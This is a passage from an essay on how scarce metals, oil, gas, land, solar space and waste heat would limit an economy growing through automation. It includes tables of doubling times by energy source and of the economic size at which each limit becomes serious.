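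Some minor metals are scarcer, though each has an alternative. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for less than 20 gigawatts of one type of hydrogen electrolyzer, but another type needs none. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so its supply can't grow independently, but some batteries already do without it. Dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures, makes up so little of its ore that miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths to get it. The alternative is magnets without rare earths, which are about a tenth as strong.

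One reader of the essay calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. That is a good argument against relying on common rock, but the economy would not need all of today's output. Electronics uses less than a tenth of the gold sold each year, and most of the gold ever mined is in vaults and jewelry. Silver is harder to spare because industry uses more than half of it.

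Fast growth would also exhaust mineral resources much sooner than today's extraction rates suggest. The world's lithium resources would last almost 500 years at today's rate, or 48 years at ten times that rate. If extraction doubled every year, they would last nine years, and known iron ore resources would last about eight. By then the economy would be hundreds of times larger and would probably be using other materials, but it would have had less than a decade to develop them.

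### Oil and electricity

Unlike copper, oil cannot be reused after it is burned. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took about 500 billion barrels. Building three more like it would use up the recoverable oil that remains.

Oil would probably run short sooner than that, because vehicles, heating and chemical plants would also use it during construction. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take a total of 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. At that rate, the remaining oil would run out when the stock reached about two and a half to three times its present size.

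A reader objected that companies already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel, and that building capital relies less on oil than on other fossil fuels. Binder replied that the estimate covers only today's production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes. Gas would not run short until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times as large, and coal could last much longer. But the atmosphere is also a fixed input, and burning enough coal to support such an economy would be catastrophic for the climate.

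The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants. These need more capital than fossil fuels, so growth would be slower. The table's growth rates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and the last column adds Binder's building delays using the formula from the previous section.

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time with building delays |
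|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |

The nuclear and solar rows use costs projected for 2030. All the rows assume that nobody consumes anything. If owners reinvested 54% of net output, as in Binder's case with consumption, the solar economy would double about every three years.

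The reader who objected to the oil estimate also pointed out that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply of solar power. Binder agreed, and added that batteries can be expensive. An economy that ran only on solar power would therefore grow more slowly than the table shows, because it would have to either buy more batteries or run its factories mainly by day. Nuclear plants avoid the storage problem, but recent ones have often taken five to ten years to build, much longer than the delays assumed here.

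Energy costs would have to rise enormously to slow growth to its present rate. If every kind of mining and drilling needed twenty times as much capital, the automated economy would still double about every four years.

### Which limit comes first?

The table lists these limits in terms of the size of the whole world economy.

| Limit | Size at which it becomes serious | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 2.5 to 4 times today's | Slows growth by forcing a switch to energy that needs more capital |
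| Copper and nickel | 5 to 10 times | Raises costs and makes builders use other metals |
| Natural gas | 8 to 10 times | Same as oil |
| Land | No single point | Slows growth slightly with every doubling |
| Space for solar panels, or waste heat | Around 60 times | Stops growth in energy use on Earth |

The last row is a rough calculation. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. After six doublings of output, it would use nearly 1,300 if energy use grew at the same pace. Nuclear plants supplying that much would release heat equal to about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet roughly as much as today's greenhouse gases do. Solar panels would add less heat, but they would cover between a tenth and a fifth of all land, even allowing for the efficiency of electric machines, so the economy would again depend on land for its energy, as it did before coal.

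So a shortage of underground resources seems unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Binder estimates that ten times today's physical output would nearly be enough to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. Growth much beyond sixtyfold would require either output that needs less energy or industry somewhere other than the Earth's surface.

A single country could grow more before reaching the same limits. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it alone automated, its economy would have to grow about thirteenfold before world output quadrupled. That takes almost four doublings, instead of two if every economy grew together. At first it could buy oil and copper much as South Korea did, at prices set by other countries' demand. After two or three doublings it would be by far the largest buyer, and its own demand would drive up prices.
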